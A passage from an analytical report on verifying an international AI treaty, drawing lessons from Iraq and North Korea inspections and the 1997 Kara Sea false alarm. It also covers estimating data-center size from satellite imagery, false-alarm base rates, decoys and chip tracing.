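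Iraq could repeat a refusal with much less effort than the United States could repeat a threat, because an Iraqi official could block a team by keeping a gate shut, while the United States had to send troops and aircraft to make its threats believable. *Conflict Narrowly Averted in Iraq*, an article in Disarmament Diplomacy, concludes that the February 1998 agreement almost certainly prevented military strikes. By November the United States was again preparing to strike.

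Sanctions were the main penalty for Iraq's obstruction. The Council suspended its regular sanctions reviews in June 1997, which delayed the relief that Iraq wanted most. But cooperation had not brought relief either. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders were trapped, because new disclosures made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial also kept them in place. Aziz blamed UNSCOM in a June 1997 letter described by the Iraq Inquiry. He complained that the two sides had agreed to review and close the missile, chemical and biological files one by one, but that UNSCOM had then switched to large-scale inspections.

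### Accusations of spying

In September 1996 Iraq's foreign minister accused the United States of using UNSCOM to collect military intelligence, and Ekéus called the charge baseless. In October 1997 Iraq gave American inspectors a week to leave and demanded an end to flights by the American U-2, which it called a spy plane.

UNSCOM depended on foreign intelligence. The U-2 had flown 316 missions for it by October 1996, and governments supplied most of its inspectors and many of its leads. To search for hidden documents, it also had to study the movements and communications of Saddam Hussein's guards, and this information would have helped anyone planning to attack him.

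Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that U.S. intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces for their own purposes. Scott Ritter, an American former chief inspector, made similar accusations and later described the eavesdropping in a memoir. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for any government. The reports came too late to cause the 1998 breakdown, but they made it harder to argue for UNSCOM's return. An AI inspectorate that relied on American or Chinese intelligence would face the same suspicion, particularly if its inspectors entered military data centers.

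### How the inspections ended

In August 1998 Iraq stopped UNSCOM's disarmament work. The Security Council unanimously called this "totally unacceptable," according to the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*. Iraq still ended all cooperation on October 31, but on November 14, facing air strikes, it promised to cooperate fully. Less than a month later, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of the ruling Baath Party's Baghdad headquarters and demanded a written list of what they were looking for, as IPS reported in *Iraq Again Obstructs UN Arms Inspectors* (1998).

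Butler reported on December 15 that Iraq had not kept its promise and had imposed new restrictions (Aita, *The UN Special Commission Reports No Progress with Iraq*, 1998). Annan told the Council that the record was "a mixed picture" (Iraq Inquiry). UNSCOM withdrew its staff, and the United States and Britain began bombing the next day. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return (IPS, *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work*, 1999).

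UNSCOM had not run out of capacity. Its cash nearly ran out at the end of 1996, but Iraq began selling oil under a UN program that December, and part of the revenue paid for inspections. UNSCOM expected long-term monitoring to cost more than $75 million a year. A shortage of expertise was harder to fix, because governments usually lent specialists for only three to six months, which was too little time to learn the details of Iraq's programs. More staff and money would have improved UNSCOM's analysis but would not have gotten inspectors into the Baath Party headquarters.

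The United States and Britain were also still willing to use force, as they showed by bombing Iraq in December. But the bombing did not restore access, and it gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors out permanently.

The agreement among the Council's permanent members broke down first. They kept condemning Iraq together until late 1998, but they no longer agreed on what should follow. By October 1997, the Washington Institute's *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997) was describing responses of "diminishing vigor." That month France, Russia and China abstained on a resolution that threatened travel restrictions, and six days later Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Iraq was exploiting the split. France had joined the air raids of January 1993 but took no part in those of December 1998. France, Russia and China abstained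 again when the Council created a successor to UNSCOM in December 1999, according to another Washington Institute analysis.

An AI treaty could reach this point much sooner. Iraq had lost a war, had no veto on the Security Council and needed the Council's permission to sell its oil, yet the inspections lasted less than eight years. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each have a veto, and nobody could credibly threaten to bomb either country.

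### Weapons destroyed and weapons that no longer existed

UNSCOM accomplished a great deal despite Iraq's obstruction. By 1997 it had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agents. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological agents. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA removed all known nuclear material that Iraq could have used in weapons.

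Patient accounting helped UNSCOM uncover the biological program, which Iraq had denied since 1991. In 1994 UNSCOM compared Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, with the amounts Iraq could explain. The gap strengthened suspicions about Al Hakam, and Iraq admitted to an offensive program on July 1, 1995, five weeks before Kamel fled.

Accounting also produced false alarms. Helfont (2023) recalls in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that no weapons of mass destruction turned up after the 2003 invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had probably destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. For most of the 1990s, then, UNSCOM was looking partly for weapons that no longer existed.

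Inspectors had good reasons to keep looking. Iraq had lied repeatedly, had hidden documents until 1995, and could not prove what it had destroyed. For example, it said it had melted down missile parts and equipment, which should have left about 200 tons of metal, but inspectors could verify only 50 tons. Gaps like this occupied UNSCOM for years, as unresolved decoys might have. A state that secretly scrapped unregistered AI chips and later admitted having owned them would leave a similar gap, so a treaty should require witnesses and serial numbers whenever chips are destroyed.

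### Did Iraq use decoys?

There is no good evidence that Iraq built sham facilities or staged suspicious activity to waste inspections. The appendix on Iraqi obstruction in UNSCOM's January 1999 report describes false declarations, hidden equipment, purged computers and convoys that moved during inspections, but no dummy sites.

Iraq planted pieces of ordinary warheads at places where it claimed to have destroyed warheads built for chemical or biological agents, so that inspectors would think they had accounted for everything. It was trying to end an investigation, not start one as a decoy facility would. When inspectors found pieces of the special warheads at another site in 1997, Iraq claimed that a farmer had dug them up, carried them a kilometer and reburied them two meters deep. It dropped this story the following February.

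In July 1996 Iraqi officials explained some suspicious truck movements by saying that the trucks had carried concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles. They later refused to let inspectors see the pillars. The trucks might have carried real missiles, dummies or ordinary building material. Real missiles are less likely, because the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991. But the UN reports contain no evidence that anyone moved the pillars to attract inspectors.

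During standoffs in June 1996, the U-2 photographed convoys moving at security sites near presidential areas. UNSCOM believed the convoys were connected with concealment. Some could have been diversions, but no published evidence supports this.

Iraq had little reason to build decoys. UNSCOM could visit as many sites as its staff could handle, so a dummy site would not have used up a scarce inspection, and refusing entry was easier than building a decoy. Iraq's choice is therefore weak evidence of what a state would do under a treaty that allowed only twenty inspections a year, especially if openly refusing one carried a heavy penalty.

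## When an accusation led to an empty site

Iraq gained by keeping inspectors out, but a state could also gain by letting them in to find nothing. Nobody has shown that a state has arranged such a visit. However, between 1997 and 2003 the United States made three accusations that later proved mistaken. It suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test, North Korea of building an underground reactor and, together with Britain, Iraq of keeping banned weapons. The harm these mistakes did to the accuser is a rough guide to what a state could gain by causing one.

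### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze plutonium production at Yongbyon, its main nuclear center, in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. International inspectors monitored Yongbyon, so American intelligence agencies began looking for secret work elsewhere. Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, warns in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that people who firmly believe in hidden activity are likely to think they have found it even where there is none. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) held that belief, and its director had told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons program despite any agreement.

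In 1998 the DIA identified a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon, as a secret plutonium plant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists the grounds for suspicion. Workers had dug out enough soil to make room for a reactor, the dams and pipeline could have been part of a cooling system, and the same military crew had built Yongbyon.

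The CIA and other agencies considered this evidence circumstantial. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones (1998), a former American diplomat who had made thirteen trips to North Korea, explained why tunnels prove little in that country. He wrote that its army remembered the American bombing of the Korean War and had put many factories and most military installations underground. Very few North Korean tunnels were therefore nuclear sites, however suspicious this one looked.

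The disagreement became public on August 17, 1998, when the New York Times reported the DIA's view. Quinones blamed the leak on intelligence officials who wanted a tougher policy. Two weeks after the report, North Korea fired a missile over Japan, and some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil. Congress eventually approved $35 million, on condition that the president certify that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the agreement.

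Wit (2019), in *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea*, recalls that Washington had to demand access whether or not the site was real, because the uncertainty helped opponents of the agreement. The DIA was almost alone in its view, yet Kumchang-ri became the most urgent site to inspect. A state that staged suspicious activity might need to convince only one foreign agency, if that agency's view leaked and domestic politics made it impossible for the accuser to leave the question open.

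### What North Korea got for opening the site

The Agreed Framework gave the United States no right to enter Kumchang-ri, so North Korea could bargain over access. It reportedly asked for $300 million and a million tons of food. After four rounds of talks, the two governments announced a deal on March 16, 1999, which the Arms Control Association describes in *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. Americans could visit in May and return later, and the United States would support a project to improve North Korean potato farming.

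American officials insisted that food aid was purely humanitarian and not payment for access. But *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin 2005), a report for Congress, calls a pledge of over 500,000 tons of food a quid pro quo for the visit. Froscher puts the amount at 400,000 tons and NTI at 600,000. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced 400,000 tons on May 17, three days before the inspectors reached the tunnels.

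According to Manyin's yearly figures, American food aid rose from 200,000 tons in fiscal 1998 to about 695,000 in 1999, then fell to 265,000 in 2000. The increase in 1999 was worth about $150 million. Probably only part of that was in return for the visit, because North Korea was suffering a famine and some of the food may have been pledged in 1998, before the deal.

An AI treaty that gave inspectors a right of entry would remove most of this gain, because a state could not formally demand concessions for access it already owed, though it could still seek them informally if the treaty's council was slow to enforce the right.

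### Three days underground

Before the team left, DIA analysts showed it a plastic scale model of the mountain, with a peak that lifted off to reveal a nuclear reactor in a cavern. The real mountain contained unfinished tunnels, most of them bare rock.

The fourteen Americans were at the site from May 20 to 22. They measured and filmed every underground area and crossed the complex several times by routes they chose themselves. They found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the official report reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The US government concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. FAS's *Kumchangni* notes that, according to the same report, the site could hold such a facility after substantial modifications.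 A year later, a second team found the tunnels unchanged, according to the State Department (2000).

The official report praised North Korea's cooperation, but Wit, who led the team, remembers a rougher ending. On the last day, soldiers caught one of the intelligence analysts sketching some barracks, which were off limits under the agreed rules. The soldiers held the whole team in a conference room for hours, and the Americans had to leave their notebooks behind, though they kept their videotapes. The careless sketch could have given North Korea an excuse to accuse the inspectors of spying, if it had wanted one.

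Nine months had passed since the leak, long enough to remove a great deal of equipment. State Department spokesman James Rubin answered this objection by saying that construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would arrive (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, 1999). His argument is convincing for a tunnel, because nobody can easily turn a finished reactor hall back into bare rock. It would not work for a warehouse with a large power supply, which could have held AI chips the week before an inspection.

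### Why did North Korea dig the tunnels?

North Korea said at various times that the site served national security and that it stored food. CNN (2013) reported that its purpose was still unknown. An ordinary military or industrial shelter fits Quinones's account of the country best. North Korea might instead have planned a nuclear plant and stopped early, but the layout should then have been better suited to a reactor or reprocessing plant. NTI also reports a defector's claim that the tunnels vented fumes from an underground uranium mill. The mill was supposedly 30 kilometers away, which seems a very long way to pipe exhaust, and the inspectors saw no equipment for it.

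Some people have suggested that Kumchang-ri was a bluff. A 2005 press article, republished by Global Policy Forum, lists it among North Korea's "clever deceptions" but offers no proof that anyone dug the tunnels to attract attention. Kim (1999), in *Response to Haksoon Paik's Essay*, joked that the Americans had paid a huge "admission fee" and that North Korea hoped the DIA would find another tourist spot every year. Kim was a pro-Pyongyang commentator living in Japan, not an official. He was not admitting to deceit, since he also boasted that North Korea had told the truth about the site from the beginning.

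The dates also make a bluff less likely. If NTI is right that satellites photographed construction there in 1989, the digging began five years before the agreement that made the site worth inspecting. North Korea most likely built the tunnels for its own reasons and then made money from American suspicion. A cheating state could do the same without building decoys, by refusing to explain an innocent building that already looked suspicious.

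### What the empty tunnels did to American credibility

The clearest damage was inside the American government. Gary Samore, who had accepted the DIA's analysis and pressed the White House to make Kumchang-ri a major issue, told CNN that this was "the biggest mistake I made in my career as a civil servant." The CNN article also reports that many officials became cautious or skeptical about later intelligence findings. Froscher calls the episode an embarrassment for the intelligence agencies, and North Korea's state news agency called it an embarrassment for the United States as a whole.

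These are recollections and opinions, and the record of later decisions is less clear. The Clinton administration still planned to inspect other suspicious sites in North Korea. Wit says those visits never happened because President George W. Bush took office and his advisers preferred confrontation, and he does not blame the empty tunnels.

The false alarm in 1998 gave North Korea little protection when the United States found evidence of a different program four years later. In October 2002 an American delegation told North Korea that the United States knew of its secret program to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. Jack Pritchard, who had worked on Asia policy under Clinton, found the new intelligence persuasive. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments in November, and the Agreed Framework collapsed. North Korea later revealed an enrichment plant.

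In the short run, however, both governments benefited. North Korea received food and a visit from the president's envoy, William Perry, and the Clinton administration kept an agreement that the suspicion might have destroyed. Under a treaty with routine inspections, an accuser could also welcome an empty result because it would help preserve the treaty.

### The Kara Sea earthquake

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a year earlier. Pellegrino (2019) notes that American officials had already seen activity at the site that resembled preparations for earlier tests. CIA analysts first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL.

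The Washington Times published the suspicion on August 28. According to the Arms Control Association, the government publicly described the event as having "explosive characteristics" but said it had reached no conclusion. Russia replied that the event was an ordinary earthquake and demanded an apology.

Seismologists could answer much of the question by finding where the tremor began. Earthquakes and explosions send out fast P waves and slower S waves, so a longer gap between their arrivals means a more distant source. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* compared this gap with the gaps for past nuclear explosions, using records from a station in northern Finland, and found that the tremor had begun at least 80 kilometers east of the test site. Records from a second station, on Spitsbergen, helped place it beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers southeast of the site.

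The ratio of P waves to S waves at frequencies above 4 hertz also matched earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces relatively weak S waves, whereas an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, produces stronger ones. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1997) wrote that his team had established the location "very quickly" and "beyond doubt". The estimated error in the location was about 10 kilometers, a small fraction of the distance to the test site. The team could not determine the depth. A depth of many kilometers might have settled the matter, since nobody can set off a bomb that far underground.

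The American government took much longer to accept this. By mid-September a classified Air Force study had concluded that a small earthquake was most likely, according to Nilsen (1997), but the White House still had no official position. George Tenet, the CIA director, withdrew the suspicion on November 4, eighty days after the tremor. In a statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Accepts 'Seismic Event' Was Not Russian Test*, he said that the event was almost certainly not nuclear and not connected with the test site, but left open whether it was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), a commentary in Nature, judged that the monitoring technology had worked very well and that American agencies "could have done better."

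Tenet did not clear Russia entirely. He said it had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August, and American officials continued to describe the activity there as similar to test preparations. The activity and the tremor had seemed to confirm each other, although they occurred more than 100 kilometers apart. AI inspectors could make a similar mistake if they counted a suspicious chip purchase and an unusual power line in another province as evidence of one violation. Analysts should first check that such signs point to the same building.

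The accusation was politically useful because President Clinton was about to ask the Senate to ratify the test ban. A Russian spokesman suggested that the media charges were connected with the ratification debate, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. FAS predicted that the tremor would play a key role in arguments over whether anyone could verify the treaty. Opponents could point to eighty days of official doubt, while supporters could point to how quickly seismologists had located such a small event.

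The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, but there is no good evidence that the tremor changed the result, and little evidence that the mistake weakened later American accusations. The documented effects were a diplomatic quarrel and several weeks of investigation. No inspector had to travel, because existing data were enough to assess the alarm. Officials caused the harm by accusing Russia before that work was finished.

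### Tips and empty sites in Iraq, 2002–03

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 for the first time since UNSCOM withdrew in 1998. The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) had replaced UNSCOM, and the IAEA again handled nuclear matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, the two bodies had carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites by mid-March 2003, which is about seven inspections a day.

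Foreign governments gave inspectors tips about where to look. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on February 14 that one tip had led to a private home containing documents about uranium enrichment. Others had led to sites with no banned items, though Blix thought those visits were still useful because they helped show that the items were absent. He did not say how many tips had been right.

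Blix also questioned how the United States interpreted some satellite images. Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented trucks at a munitions depot as a sign that Iraq was cleaning up before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the photographs were taken weeks apart and the movement could just as easily have been routine. In other cases inspectors had found conventional weapons, which armies often move for ordinary reasons.

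The inspectors did find violations. Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists 72 prohibited Al Samoud 2 missiles that Iraq destroyed under supervision and 231 illegal missile engines, of which Iraq had declared only 131. But the inspectors found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no revived nuclear program, which were the main accusations.

Empty sites did little to change the minds of those who were already convinced. A British assessment at the time held that Iraq had realized some inspections relied on intelligence, and so was moving its weapons material more carefully. On that view, one would expect inspectors to find nothing whether or not Iraq was guilty. This reasoning can be correct, since Iraq had moved evidence in the 1990s. But an accuser who uses it should say in advance what result would count against the accusation, because otherwise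 no number of inspections can settle it.

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the search that followed found no hidden stockpiles. Unlimited inspections had already produced good evidence against the accusation, but neither government waited for them to finish. A state that hopes to discredit its accusers with an empty site therefore risks that they will ignore the result and use force. Game theory models of inspection leave out this risk, which is smaller for a country with nuclear weapons because others would hesitate to invade it.

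### Did the Iraq failure make later claims less believable?

Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023) argues that the weak intelligence damaged American and British credibility and that some of the consequences persist. Arab News' *Iraq WMD failures shadow US intelligence 20 years later* likewise describes "lasting damage." Both judgments are plausible, but neither source measures how much trust other governments lost.

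A British vote in August 2013 offers more direct evidence. After a chemical attack in Syria, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. He admitted that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, and he lost by 285 votes to 272. Syria did have chemical weapons. Distrust of intelligence was only one reason for the defeat, since members also worried about entering another war, but with a margin of thirteen votes it could well have been decisive.

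The United States correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but several European governments doubted it until shortly before it began. Some of their doubt may have come from the mistaken US claims about Iraq's weapons, and some from their own analysts, who thought an invasion would be irrational. Washington published unusually detailed intelligence, and anyone could buy satellite images of the Russian troops. An accuser with a bad record can still persuade people if they can check the evidence for themselves. They could do that for a large data center, but they would have to take a tip about chips in an ordinary basement almost entirely on trust.

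Iraq also shows that someone other than the suspect can cause a false alarm. Helfont reports that scholars have found no sign in millions of pages of Iraqi records that Saddam Hussein deliberately encouraged the belief that he had banned weapons. In *Misinformed*, Ferguson (2023) attributes the false claims to a successful foreign disinformation campaign that reached American media and intelligence agencies. Under an AI treaty, exiles or a third country that wanted a confrontation might use false claims to send inspectors to empty buildings. The visits would be wasted even though the inspected party had done nothing to provoke them.

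### How much trust should one empty site cost?

None of the three accusations went through a treaty procedure with penalties for abusive requests, so the accuser lost only trust. A simple calculation shows how large that loss could reasonably be. Suppose other governments think an accuser is equally likely to be careful, with 90% of its accusations correct, or careless, with 30% correct. They would give its first accusation a 60% chance of being right. If inspectors then find an empty site, the chance that the accuser is careful falls to:

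(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%

After one accusation leads to an empty site, the accuser's next accusation has about a 38% chance of being right. A single failure greatly reduces the accuser's credibility because careful accusers rarely fail.

Suppose everyone knows that decoys have halved both success rates, to 45% and 15%. The first accusation then has a 30% chance of being right, and an empty site lowers the chance for the next one only to 27%. Governments would learn little about the accuser from an empty site, because even a careful accuser would often fail. But they would be skeptical of every accusation from the start.

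Proof that a site was a decoy would help the accuser's reputation, because the accuser would look deceived rather than careless. But it would also weaken the case for inspecting similar-looking sites, unless analysts learned from the decoy how to recognize others.

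## Recognizing data centers from outside and the number of innocent look-alikes

Analysts can usually recognize a data center from outside if it draws more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center that draws about 1 MW looks much like a hospital or a supermarket. At any size, analysts can see the power and cooling equipment from outside but not the chips, so an empty building with the right equipment can pass for a full one. Records of where chips went are the best way to tell the two apart.

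### Cooling units, generators and substations

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a nonprofit research institute finds and measures AI data centers for its public catalog. Its analysts look for three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories:

- cooling units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building;
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the walls;
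- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid.

These features vary by country. Chinese substations, for example, often sit inside plain rectangular buildings with only the cables visible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

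Other signs show whether a site is running. A satellite image from August 2026 shows colored streaks on some cooling fans at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The streaks suggest the fans were turning, so Epoch AI counts the building they cool as operational and the unfinished one beside it as under construction. Servers also give off heat, and a thermal-imaging satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish details 3.5 meters across, which is probably enough to show which buildings are warm. Electricity records are useful too, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night.

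To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products then converts fan size and number into cooling capacity. The next step is:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

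At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The larger errors come from misidentifying equipment. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are easy to underestimate because they have no obvious fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

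The method measures what the building could support, so an empty hall with a full set of chillers would get the same estimate as a working one. A decoy with only a few cheap fans would look small, and its builder would have to buy real cooling equipment to make it look large.

### Why the signs fade below 10 megawatts

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a classifier that identifies data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The paper does not give the number of large sites in the sample. It also gives no false-alarm rate, and without one the perfect score means little, because a classifier that flagged every building would also find every large data center. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge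 that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic. It considers automated detection mostly conceptual for now and warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to identify unless their location is already known. Both assessments could be right, because recognizing a data center in a chosen image is easier than searching a whole country for one.

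*Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) describes a similar search, in which a model looks for biodigesters, plants that turn organic waste into gas. The model raises many false alarms because biodigesters resemble farms, oil storage and industrial zones. The researchers reviewed its detections by hand and, in each round, retrained it on the 100 mistakes it had been most confident about. Treaty analysts could retrain their own model in the same way on every innocent building or decoy that inspectors identify. But an opponent may also attack the model itself, a threat Jingjie He (2026) discusses in *The emerging AI battlespace*, so people should check its results before anyone requests an inspection.

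Koopmanschap and Barten explain the 10 MW limit by the cooling equipment that each size of data center needs.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

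Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings with under 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside one of these smaller buildings is suspicious. Cooling towers are uneconomical below 5 to 10 MW, so inspectors can't rely on them to recognize smaller data centers, such as a hundred H100s in a 12-meter container.

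Power use becomes less distinctive in the same way. An electricity company would notice a steady 10 MW load, although smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories have similar ones. A steady 0.1 MW load could belong to any of millions of businesses. A state could also generate its own power off the grid, where no electricity company would record it. Power records still complement overhead imagery, because a building that looks ordinary from above may draw a suspicious amount of power. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect vibration and noise from cooling equipment only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a country.

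These signs depend on power, so the amount of computing that a state can hide depends on how efficient its chips are. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, or roughly 4,800 H100-equivalents for every 10 MW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 12,400 for every 10 MW, based on Epoch AI's figures. A state using Huawei's chips would therefore reach the visible range with less than half as much computing as a state using the chips at Abilene. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW building could hold ten times as much computing after five years, and satellites would miss much larger violations than they do now.

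Among data centers of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, decoys would help most near the top of the range, where there are few innocent look-alikes. Near the bottom, a large country already has so many buildings with the same chillers that a few dozen decoys would add little.

### How many innocent look-alikes exist

In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite the estimate, say it was probably too low because it left out many Chinese and company-owned sites. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, though some of these may be smaller than 10 MW.

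The newest inventory, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), counts 9,946 data centers of all sizes worldwide. Its researchers examined 451 possible AI sites and found enough public evidence to confirm 181, less than 2% of all the data centers counted. They left the rest unresolved instead of assuming those sites had no AI chips. Treaty analysts would need the same caution, but it would leave them with thousands of buildings they could neither confirm as AI sites nor rule out.

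The relevant power cutoff for hidden clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents is about 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten could only narrow the number of data centers above that cutoff to between 1,325 and 30,000. Adding hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges would make the list of candidate sites far longer.

Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to distinguish from AI data centers because they also run computers around the clock. In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 US mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. That count is now dated. Some mining companies have since moved into AI, so inspectors can't rule out a building just because it began as a cryptocurrency mine.

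Unfinished projects also cause false alarms. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a search for American projects whose developers often hide behind obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Companies usually have commercial reasons for this secrecy, but a treaty analyst would see a large building with an unknown owner.

Public announcements can be misleading too. On April 21, 2025, the developer Khazna said that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from eighteen days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase. In Wisconsin, Microsoft paused the second phase of its project in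 January 2025. An ordinary commercial project can have a half-empty building, a secretive owner and a false completion date, and an accuser who found all three might well call it a decoy.

### Why most alarms would be false without any decoys

The chance that an alarm is real depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the detector. Bayes' rule combines the two. If V means that a site is a real violation and A means that it triggers an alarm, then:

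P(V given A) = P(A given V) × P(V) / [P(A given V) × P(V) + P(A given not V) × P(not V)]

Suppose a country has 1,000 large buildings with steady power use, and one of them hides AI chips. Satellite analysts flag a real violation 90% of the time and an innocent building 5% of the time. The chance that a flagged building is the real one is:

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 1.8%

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the analysts would have about 51 alarms, 50 of them false, even though nobody had staged anything. Halving the rate to 2.5% would still leave about 25 false alarms. The 5% rate is only an illustration, and the true rate could easily be higher.

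Now suppose the state adds 100 decoys, and analysts flag 90% of them because they look like the real site. The number of alarms rises to 141, and the chance that any given alarm is real falls to 0.6%. If inspectors have twenty visits, choose at random among the alarms, and always recognize a violation, their chance of finding the real site falls from 35% to 13%, even though the share of false alarms rises only from 98% to more than 99%.

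A second, independent source of evidence would help a great deal. Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of linking a suspicious chip shipment to the real site, but only a 2% chance of linking one to any given innocent building or decoy. Inspectors first visit the flagged sites linked to suspicious shipments, then use their remaining visits on other flagged sites chosen at random.

| | No decoys | 100 decoys |
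|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarms | 51 | 141 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Chance of finding the site with 20 visits, satellites only | 35% | 13% |
| Chance of finding the site with 20 visits, satellites and chip records | 62% | 51% |

With chip records, the 100 decoys lower the chance of detection by less than a fifth, instead of almost two-thirds. The improvement depends on how often smugglers leave traces. If investigators could link a shipment to the real site only 10% of the time, inspectors facing 100 decoys would find the site 19% of the time.

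The second source must also be independent of the first. Aerial photographs would add little, because a decoy that looks real in satellite images looks much the same from an aircraft. Chip records are more useful because putting up a convincing building does not create a record of chips arriving. A state could stage an order through a front company, but investigators could compare the order with the manufacturer's deliveries. If the state sent real chips to the building to make the records match, the building would no longer be an empty decoy.

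### Following the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

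These totals are already out of date. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. But ownership remains concentrated, which makes tracing easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

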